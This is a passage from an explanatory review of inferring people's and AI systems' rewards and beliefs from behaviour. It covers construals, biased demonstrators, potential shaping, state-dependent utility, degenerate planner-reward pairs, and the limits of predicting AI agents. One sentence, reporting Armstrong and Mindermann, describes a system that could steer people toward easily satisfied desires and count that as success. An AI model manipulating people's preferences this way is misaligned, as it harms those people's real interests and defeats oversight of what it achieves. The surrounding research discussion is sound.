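Someone can also act on a false internal model because they have simplified the problem. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call this simplified picture a construal. A person who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in it while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that the person does distinguish them might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

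In their main example, Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery to the coffee at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who knows about the unlocked door concludes that she prefers the restaurant's coffee.

Their remedy, inverse construal, gives a joint probability to the reward R and the simplified transition model p̃ that the person plans with:

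P(R, p̃ | walk) ∝ P(R, p̃) × Π π(a | s; R, p̃),

where the product runs over the steps of the walk. The observer has to list the possible simplifications beforehand. This is a much smaller set than all possible internal models, and it is where the method gets its power.

Rane and colleagues also quote a bound from earlier work on how much a learner can lose by assuming the true transition model instead of the demonstrator's own:

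γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between the two models).

The last factor adds up the differences in the probabilities of all the possible results of an action. If the robot thinks its wheels grip 79% of the time and they really grip 80%, this sum is 0.02. The bound is then 9% of the gap between the best and worst possible totals at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 99% of the gap, so it rules out almost nothing. The bound doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because it grows with the largest reward and their proofs allow arbitrarily large rewards.

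To test the idea, Rane and colleagues built three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks have notches, slightly lighter squares that a traveller can walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated traveller prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. It reaches the pink goal in the one maze where the way is open and settles for yellow in the other two.

Standard IRL assumes that the traveller knows about the notches. Under that assumption, one journey must be a mistake if the traveller prefers yellow, and two must be mistakes if the traveller prefers pink, so standard IRL confidently but wrongly concluded that the traveller preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that the traveller preferred pink and did not see the notches, which explains all three journeys without any mistakes.

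A hundred people then watched the same journeys and judged what each traveller preferred and whether they knew about the notches.

| Simulated traveller | People who judged the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices the notches | 99% |
| Prefers yellow, notices the notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice the notches | 98% |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice the notches | 70% |

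Even the 70% is well above chance, so most people can do what standard IRL could not. But the instructions had told participants that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches, so they didn't have to think of this explanation themselves. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and 0.76 with those of standard IRL, but these figures come from only four cases.

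As in the food-truck experiments, people observed simulated travellers, so the results don't show whether inverse construal can recover a real person's preferences. Rane and colleagues accept that their hard-coded list of simplifications would be inadequate in real settings, where there are countless features a person might ignore.

### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that false beliefs can make the observer's job easier as well as harder, if the observer knows what kind of mistake the person makes. This is because a biased agent may behave differently depending on what it wants in situations where a perfectly rational agent would do the same thing regardless.

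They model each bias as a change to one part of the planning calculation. An optimist, for example, plans with

p̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]),

so good outcomes seem more likely than they are, and more so as ω grows. Someone who overestimates their control over events raises every probability to a power n and rescales. With n = 2, an action that succeeds 80% of the time seems to succeed 94% of the time.

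In one test, a simulated person crosses slippery ice with a hole in it and two prizes in different directions. From certain cells, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so the observer can't infer their preference from the move. An optimist risks the hole and heads straight for the larger prize.

Chan and colleagues compared the biases on 20 small random MDPs, with 64 possible reward functions in each. After 30 observed steps, an observer who knew the agent's bias could infer the reward better than from rational behaviour, for at least one setting of every bias but one. Optimism helped most, followed by the bias about control with n = 0.1, which represents an agent that believes it has almost no influence over what happens. These results don't show that mistakes usually help, because Chan and colleagues chose the best setting for each bias before comparing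 them, and many other settings made the inference worse.

The clearest example was a simulated car that had to merge into traffic and had one of four reward functions. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whichever reward function it had, and the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. When it planned only three steps ahead, it would drive off the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, and the observer's typical probability for the true one rose to 50%.

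Chan and colleagues also proved that in some tasks an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but can learn it completely from softmax choice. A perfectly rational delivery robot takes a 2-step detour every time, whether m is 3 or 9. With softmax choice and α = 1, it takes the detour 73% of the time if m is 3 and 99.9% of the time if m is 9, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell the two values apart.

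The advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong kind of mistake. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise for people with other biases, the inferred rewards were often worse than if the observer had kept to their prior. But observers often still did better than with softmax noise if they assumed the right bias but got its strength wrong, or knew that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

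This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, which give no guarantee for a model that is slightly wrong. The two are compatible because the theorems cover the worst possible reward function, while the simulations average over a short list of ordinary ones. The average is probably the better guide for a robot that helps people with everyday tasks, but only if the list includes what those people really want.

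Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more from them. They did not test this or their other results on real people. They explain that experimenters can't choose a person's biases and have no independent record of the person's true reward function to check an inference against.

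## Can behaviour alone separate beliefs from desires?

Without an independent record of what a person wants, an observer can't work out the person's desires and beliefs from behaviour, however much data they have. Suppose a colleague watches the office worker for so many mornings that they know the exact probability of every action in every situation. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would still fit the record perfectly, and watching for more mornings wouldn't rule them out. Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would single out one value for it.

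Behaviour does not uniquely determine an agent's rewards, even if the agent has true beliefs and chooses well. If its beliefs may be false, a strong desire combined with doubt can produce the same behaviour as a weaker desire combined with confidence. If it may also choose badly, its behaviour is consistent with every possible desire.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Take the easiest case for the observer. The worker's beliefs are true, the observer knows the discount factor, and the worker follows softmax choice with α = 1. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator in the softmax formula, which leaves

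ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

A worker who walks to the café 95% of the time has a Q-value for walking that is about 3 higher than the one for staying. The values could be 7 and 4, or 107 and 104, because behaviour identifies only differences between Q-values, as Rawat and Rust point out. This doesn't matter for a single choice, but in a longer plan the value of each state affects the Q-values of the actions that lead there. The observer can therefore shift value between states without changing the behaviour they predict.

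To see how, pick any number h(s) for each state and change the reward function to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

This change is called potential shaping. The agent collects a discounted h on its way into a state and pays h back on its way out. Suppose that each state is now worth V(s) − h(s) instead of V(s). The new Q-values are

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s),

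because the terms with h(s′) cancel. Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does the behaviour. The value of the state also falls by h(s), as supposed.

The charging-bay rewards in the last section (900 for entering, −100 for each further step in the bay and −1,000 for leaving) are an example, with h = 1,000 for the bay and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, a robot with these rewards behaves just like one that doesn't care about the bay.

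The two robots can behave differently once the transition model changes. Suppose a side road leads into the bay, and the observer has recorded the 900 as part of the reward for taking that road. Builders then reroute the road around the bay. A robot that doesn't care about the bay treats the new road like any other. A robot with the shaped reward function gets 900 for taking the road and never loses the 1,000. Even an endless series of steps reduces its total reward by only 10 at γ = 0.9, so this robot takes the side road however long the detour.

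The observer could have avoided this by attributing the bonus of 900 to arriving at the bay, because the bonus would then have disappeared along with the arrival. But in the old yard, taking the road and arriving at the bay always occurred together, so the observer could not tell from the record which description was right.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the observer sets the reward to r(s, a) = ln π(a | s). This reward fits any softmax behaviour perfectly. It also makes every state worth 0, so the agent has no reason to plan and enjoys each habit for its own sake. The states are still worth 0 if actions lead to different states than before, so the observer will predict the same habits in every environment. If the café closes for good, the observer will expect the worker to keep walking there, like a program that had only copied the worker's behaviour.

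### Doubt and desire

Now suppose the worker's beliefs may be false. The worker will accept up to 10 units of effort to reach a café. They might value its coffee at 20 and think there is a 50% chance that the café is open, or value the coffee at 10 and be sure the café is open. Valuing the coffee at 100 and thinking the chance is 10% would also fit.

If a colleague tells the worker that the café is open, and the worker believes it, the most they will accept rises to 20 in the first case, stays at 10 in the second and rises to 100 in the third. The observer can then work out the earlier belief by dividing the old limit by the new one. This method requires the desire to stay the same and the observer to know about the change in belief.

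Economists often measure beliefs with bets instead. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the café is open should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. But this assumes that a dollar is worth as much to them when the café is open as when it is closed. That assumption is reasonable for a café but less so for things people care about deeply.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she might value money far more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If each dollar is then worth 81 times as much to her, the same decision implies she gives him only a 10%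 chance.

Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't solve the problem. A standard scoring rule pays less the further her forecast is from the result. But the money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so she would do best to report a 90% chance of recovery even if she believed it was 10%.

No set of bets on his recovery can settle the matter. Write μ(s) for her probability of state s and uₛ for the value she places on money in that state. She chooses between bets by comparing

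Σ μ(s) uₛ(payment in s).

If we replace μ with any other set of probabilities μ̃ that gives every state a nonzero probability, and each uₛ with uₛ × μ(s)/μ̃(s), every product in the sum stays the same, and so does every choice she would make between bets. Economists call this the identification problem for state-dependent utility. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of probability rests on such choices, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

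Savage could accept this partly because an insurer can predict which policies she will buy without knowing her true belief. Other people might need to know it. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of the work, imagines that the husband's employer relies on his wife's judgement and will renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. An employer who inferred her belief from the insurance she bought would renew the contract even though she thought recovery very unlikely.

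The same trade-off between the reward and the internal model arises in longer plans. Rawat and Rust show how far the data fall short by counting unknowns. In a yard with 10 states and 4 actions, unlimited data give the observer only 30 numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and so only three are free. But there are 401 unknowns: 40 rewards, 360 free transition probabilities and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust's formula gives a slightly different total because it leaves out one reward per state and ignores the fact that the transition probabilities add up to 1. They write that there are "more equations than unknowns", but must mean the reverse.

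Assuming that the robot's beliefs are true removes the 360 transition probabilities from the list of unknowns, and fixing the discount factor removes one more. The observer must still infer 40 rewards from only 30 numbers, so ten values remain free, which are the values of h(s), one for each state.

### The agent that always chooses the worst

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. (Here p no longer stands for a transition probability.) The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

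They then prove that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R, we can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces the policy π. Here are five pairs of planner and reward function that fit the delivery robot equally well.

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid steps (−1 each) and mud (−3) | Picks the best route |
| To take steps (+1 each) and cross mud (+3) | Picks the worst route |
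| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed policy |
| To do exactly what it does (+1) | Takes the largest immediate reward |
| Not to do what it does (−1) | Takes the smallest immediate reward |

The robot in the second row loves mud and always does the opposite of what would satisfy it. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged in any yard, so watching it somewhere else doesn't help. This is a worse problem than potential shaping, which a change of environment can reveal. An assistant that accepted the second row's explanation would spread mud over the yard to please the robot.

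Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how much an assistant could lose by knowing nothing about the reward function. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest pair gives the observer little reason to reject the last three pairs in the table, even though explanations like the robot that loves mud seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A pair that fits the behaviour can't be much simpler than the policy alone, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The last three pairs consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

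Describing the true pair probably takes more information, because the description has to separate what the person wants from what they get wrong. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their planning would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

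Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they doubt that anyone could define "true pair" precisely without first solving the problem. But the argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture. In any reasonable programming language, reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function adds only a few characters. The true pair and its exact opposite are almost equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring simple explanations.

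Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the last three pairs in the table, but not the opposite of the true pair, which only adds a minus sign to each half.

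Nobody seriously suspects that people want the opposite of everything they pursue, and a mild assumption rules it out. More similar explanations are harder to tell apart. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, either they now want the product, or the advertisement pushed them into a purchase that doesn't serve what they want. Both explanations fit the purchase and anything else the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system which both helps and influences people can gain by adopting the first explanation, because it can then steer people towards desires that are easy to satisfy and count this as a success.

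### What the observer has to add

To get further, the observer needs information or assumptions that the behaviour doesn't contain. The table compares the main options.

| What the observer adds | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for one action in each state | Which shaped reward function is right | Whether the agent has false beliefs or plans badly |
| A second, sufficiently different environment | The same, except for a constant | Whether the agent has false beliefs or plans badly |
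| The whole reward function | What the agent believes, if the observer knows how it plans | How it plans |
| Bets on a related fact | What the agent believes | Whether the agent reasons by Bayes' rule |
| Practice tasks with known goals | How the agent plans | Whether it plans in the same way elsewhere |
| A limit on how badly each demonstrator does | Which reward functions are impossible | Which of the remaining ones is right |

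In the yard with 10 states, knowing the reward for one action in each state supplies the ten missing numbers. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues (not the team that taught people about robots' priorities). Readers can stop at any chapter, and the researchers assume that stopping is worth 0. They can then determine the value of reading on and predict how readers would respond to different prices.

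Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". If readers actually feel relieved or guilty when they give up on a story, the model will still fit their past behaviour perfectly, but the rewards it infers will be wrong, and its predictions about new prices may be wrong too.

A second environment avoids the need to know any reward in advance. Cao and colleagues (2021), whose result Rawat and Rust report, proved that the reward function is identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition models. We can see why from the formula for potential shaping. A wrong reward function that fits both environments has to be a shaped version of the true one in each of them, so there must be potentials h₁ and h₂ for which

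γ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) h₁(s′) − h₁(s) = γ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) h₂(s′) − h₂(s)

for every state and action. If p₁ and p₂ differ enough, only potentials that are the same in every state satisfy all these equations, and those just add a constant to the reward. In the yard, watching the robot before and after the builders reroute the side road shows whether it was after the 900.

But this works only if the robot knows about the new route. If nobody updates its map, a robot that wants the 900 will behave as it always has, since it still expects to lose the 1,000. An observer who assumes it knows about the route will wrongly conclude that it never wanted the bonus. So the second environment separates the candidate rewards only if the observer already knows the agent's beliefs.

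### When the observer knows the goal

An observer who knows the reward function can use behaviour to infer beliefs instead. Professional tennis is a good setting for this because it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied elite players' choices to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are the server's estimates of how likely each serve is to land in and to win the point.

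They compared these inferred beliefs with the success rates in the match records, and concluded that servers who choose worse directions than they could do so mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses. They estimated that choosing serve directions perfectly would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small improvements add up in tennis, since raising a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% raises their share of games won from 50% to about 62%.

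The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the researchers assume a server plans. Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. A server who plans for the whole game would have to be very pessimistic to choose the observed serve directions. A server who plans only for the current point could choose them with more accurate beliefs, and the current-point model usually fitted best.

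In nearly every case, Anderson and colleagues rejected the model in which the player plans for the whole game, because the beliefs it implied were too pessimistic compared with the real success rates. This assumes that a large error in belief is less plausible than a short planning horizon. The assumption is probably right for professionals who watch the results of their serves all year, but it was not inferred from the serves themselves. Researchers also disagree about whether the players make these mistakes at all. An earlier study of nearly 500,000 serves by Gauriot, Page and Wooders found that different serve directions won about equally often, as they should if servers choose well. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result to modelling the whole game and including serves to the body.

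Even a very simple task with a known reward leaves some ambiguity. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which people saw balls drawn from one of two cages and had to guess which cage it was. In some of the experiments, correct guesses earned money. If b is a person's belief that it was cage A, their model gives the probability of choosing A as

1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2b) × R/σ)),

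where R is the reward for a correct answer and σ is the amount of noise in the choice. Someone who is 75% sure and has R/σ = 2 chooses A 73% of the time. So does someone who is completely sure but noisier, with R/σ = 1.

Mu and colleagues separate belief from noise by varying the evidence and assuming a particular formula for how beliefs respond to it. They also note that a person's decisions may not come from a belief. For example, someone who picks cage A whenever more than three of the six balls are of a certain type doesn't need any belief about probabilities. An earlier model of the same experiments used only cutoffs of this kind.

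### Asking about something else

The observer could also measure beliefs separately, if they can avoid the problem of the wife's insurance. Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on a proxy, which is something related to her husband's recovery that she doesn't otherwise care about.

Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he gets. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. Each question fixes the state of his health, so it also fixes how much she values money, and ordinary bets will reveal her answers. Suppose they are 80% and 40%. She also knows that the overall chance of the drug is 50%, so her probability x that he recovers must satisfy

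0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5,

which gives x = 25%. This figure covers both the drug and the placebo. The chance that he gets the placebo and still recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, and the chance of the placebo is 50%, so she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo. If she thinks the placebo does nothing, this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. Combined with her decision about the insurance, the 10% then shows that she values money 81 times as much if he recovers.

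The method replaces the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health with several that are easier to defend. It assumes that once she knows how he is, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. It also assumes that she accepts the 50% figure, thinks the placebo has no effect and expects the drug to make some difference. If there is no suitable trial, Tsakas suggests other proxies, such as whether a doctor who predicted recovery is an expert or a charlatan.

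She must also reason well about probabilities, because small errors matter. If she says 45% instead of 40% in answer to the second question, the calculation gives about 6% instead of 10%. The method therefore separates her beliefs from her desires by assuming that she reasons well, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't take that for granted.

### Learning how people go wrong

Tasks with known goals can show how someone plans as well as what they believe. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to learn how players expected a lunar lander to move, assuming the players planned nearly optimally given those expectations. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, in which a flexible model of the planner starts close to softmax choice and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational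 agent.

If an observer knows the goal in even a few tasks, they can rule out a planner that always picks the worst route. For example, a robot that is known to want to avoid mud, and does avoid it, doesn't have such a planner. The observer can then use the learned planner to infer rewards in new tasks, though the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. They also have to assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistake in the new tasks as in the practice tasks, and that they identified the goals of the practice tasks correctly. If the observer assumes that a player wants to land safely, a player who crashes the lander on purpose because it looks good will appear to be a bad planner.

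Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people want or what counts as a reasonable decision. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of these, combined with enough data, would let a machine make such judgements too.

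In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Either desire explains the call when paired with the right belief, even though the two desires are opposites.

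If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her decision used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain don't have names. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand would also help, although we would still rely on ordinary assumptions about how people act on what they know.

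### Sets of possible rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express the assumption about each demonstrator's rationality as a single number ε, set by the observer, which limits how far that demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. The method then returns the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. None of the demonstrators has to be optimal, and their mistakes don't have to follow the softmax formula.

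Suppose two delivery robots have the same penalty m for driving through mud, measured in steps. One takes a 4-step detour round the mud, and the other drives through when the detour is only 2 steps. If both always took the best route, m would have to be at least 4 and at most 2, so no value would fit. If each robot may instead take a route up to 1 step worse than the best, the detour implies that m ≥ 3 and the crossing implies that m ≤ 3. Under that assumption, m is exactly 3 and both robots chose the worse route.

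Softmax choice with α = 1 also gives m = 3 if each robot appears once in the record. If the first robot appears three times as often, the feasible set stays the same, but the most likely value of m rises to about 4.8 because softmax counts more frequent behaviour as evidence of a stronger preference.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of candidate reward functions, and that the true reward function stays in the set as long as the declared limits are correct. If some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and their limits are small, the set is close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. The set can also be this close when every demonstrator is poor, provided that for each seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit rules it out.

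Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In the harder of two tests, each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. The demonstrators therefore had incomplete beliefs, although the method doesn't model what they believe. The error measure was how far the best route fell short under the reward function that the method selected, where 0 would be perfect. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method stayed near 0.55 because it treated the demonstrators' ignorance of the portals as a lack of interest in them.

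In a second experiment, a small language model learnt from five simulated demonstrators how to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools correctly. The score favoured the correct solution over a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method still needs a criterion for choosing one reward function from the set. A constant reward makes all behaviour equally good, so no demonstrator can exceed its limit under it. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline behaviour that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse.

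The limits are harder to justify. To know how far a demonstrator falls short, the observer needs some idea of the demonstrator's goal, which is what the observer is trying to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. In the yard, a limit of 2 units leaves m anywhere between 2 and 4. With a limit of half a unit, no value of m fits both robots, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. But an observer who had seen only the first robot would conclude that m is at least 3.5, with no sign of a problem.

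## How well do inferred beliefs predict behaviour in new situations?

An observer who can't tell which explanation of an agent is right may still predict what it will do. The office worker may badly want the café's coffee but doubt that the café is open, or want it less but feel sure that it is open. Both explanations predict the same walk every morning, and their predictions differ only when something changes.

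Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict about an AI system in an environment where nobody has watched it act. Unlike the worker's colleague, this observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and can assume the AI is right about what its decisions do in the environment where it trained. Even so, the observer often can't rule out any decision once the environment changes.

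### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) describes an environment as a list of rules. Each rule sets one variable from other variables and unrecorded background factors. For a hospital patient, one rule might set blood pressure from diet and fitness, and another might set recovery from blood pressure, fitness and treatment. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the rest unchanged. If a drug holds everyone's blood pressure at a healthy level, the rule for blood pressure becomes a constant, while the rule for recovery stays the same.

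We can't tell what the drug would do just from records of how blood pressure and recovery are correlated, because fitness may be a confounder that improves both.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI acts as if it had its own SCM, just as a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They make no claim about how the AI works inside. The AI's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from this SCM, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility under those beliefs.

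The AI is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision d:

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)),

where P̂ stands for the AI's probabilities, P for the true ones, v for everything the observer records, and do(d) for making decision d. This is a reasonable assumption about a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. But grounding covers only the AI's own decisions. It leaves open what the AI expects if someone else changes one of the other rules.

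### Two models that fit every record

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, and nobody records each patient's type. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments would cure each type.

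| Patient type | Good blood pressure already | Cured by, without the drug | Cured by, with the drug (first model) | Cured by, with the drug (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | no | B | neither | A |
| 3 | no | A | B | A |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Both internal models agree on this and on everything else in the hospital's records. With the drug, A cures 20% and B cures 80% under the first model, while A cures 80% and B cures 40% under the second. An AI with the first model will keep prescribing B, and one with the second will switch to A. The observer cannot tell from the records which AI the hospital has.

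The preference gap is the difference between the utilities the AI expects from two decisions in the new environment. The gap for B over A is 0.6 in the first model and −0.4 in the second.

### What an observer can rule out

An AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better than it under every internal model that fits the records. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

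Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for an intervention that fixes some variables at the value z. A grounded AI that sees context c is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions d and d*,

low(d) > high(d*), with

low(d) = u(d) q(d) / [q(d) + k(d)] and high(d) = [u(d) q(d) + k(d)] / [q(d) + k(d)].

Among the recorded results of decision d, q(d) is the share of cases where c and z occurred together, and u(d) is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. k(d) is the share of cases without z, which are the cases the intervention would change. For these, the condition uses the least favourable utilities, 0 under d and 1 under d*.

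If the AI sees nothing about a patient before deciding, both denominators equal 1. The smallest preference gap for B over A that any grounded model allows is then low(B) − high(A). In terms of the recorded probabilities under each treatment, this is

P_B(good pressure, cured) + P_A(good pressure, not cured) − 1.

In the table, the lowest possible gap for B over A is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For A over B, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. The gap for B over A can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

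The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so a grounded AI must expect the same results for them as before. For the other 60% of patients, its model can predict anything. The worst case for B is that A cures all of them and B cures none, which is what the second model predicts.

The width of the range is twice the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The observer can rule out A only if B's lead among the remaining patients outweighs any lead A might have among those whose blood pressure changes. This requires more than half of all patients to have good blood pressure already. If 60% do, B's cure rate among them must be about 67 percentage points higher than A's. If 90% do, a lead of about 11 points is enough. The bound is therefore most informative when the new environment resembles what was already common in training.

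These limits are worst cases over every model that fits, including some that a doctor would find odd, such as the second model, in which the drug stops B from working for patients of type 2 and makes A work instead. Bellot and colleagues show that causal knowledge narrows the range, such as knowing that some recorded variable accounts for everything that affects both blood pressure and recovery.

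The formula also contains no term for how often the AI chose each treatment. It relies on the results that followed each decision and on the assumption that the AI knows them. The observer therefore works out the AI's beliefs more by assuming it is competent than by looking at its choices. This requires records of every decision, so if the AI never prescribes A, the observer has no evidence about what it expects from A.

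### More environments, and changes nobody can describe

Watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range. Suppose a new hospital will fix both diet and blood pressure, and only 20% of the original patients had that combination. The range of possible gaps is then 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 wide. But if the AI is also grounded in a hospital that gives everyone the diet, and 60% of patients there have good blood pressure, the range shrinks to at most 0.8.

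At the other extreme, the AI may know that the rule for blood pressure has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule anything out in this case, whatever the records contain, because the smallest gap for any pair of decisions is −1. A little information about the change helps. In one version of the example, the share of patients with the relevant blood pressure rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons. For those patients, the smallest gap for B over A is −0.55, but the smallest gap for A over B is still −1.

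### What the AI thinks about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the AI expects the same result as it would if that person had belonged to another group. Suppose that 70% of the people in one group who get a loan repay it. The AI might believe that all of these borrowers would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group, or that none would. The counterfactual repayment rate minus the actual rate can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

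Bellot and colleagues prove that this range is always 1 wide and always includes 0. An auditor can therefore never tell from an AI's behaviour whether it believes it is being unfair in this sense or close to fair. The auditor can still check whether the results differ between groups, but that is a separate question.

Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. A decision harms a patient if the default treatment would have cured them and the chosen one doesn't. With B as the default, A must harm at least 20% of patients, because B cures 60% and A only 40%. It can harm at most 60%, the share that B cures. In the table the true figure is 40%, for types 1 and 2. In general,

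max(0, default's cure rate − decision's cure rate) ≤ harm ≤ min(default's cure rate, 1 − decision's cure rate).

These limits follow from Bellot and colleagues' definition of harm. The formula printed in their theorem is different and must be a slip, since it gives a harm of 100% when both treatments always work.

### When the AI is only roughly right

A real system will not know every probability exactly. Bellot and colleagues therefore let the AI's probability for any event differ from the true one by up to 0.1. They estimate by random sampling that the smallest gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9, because each probability in the formula can drop by 0.1 unless it is already zero. If the AI also ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when the smallest gap is larger than the differences the AI ignores.

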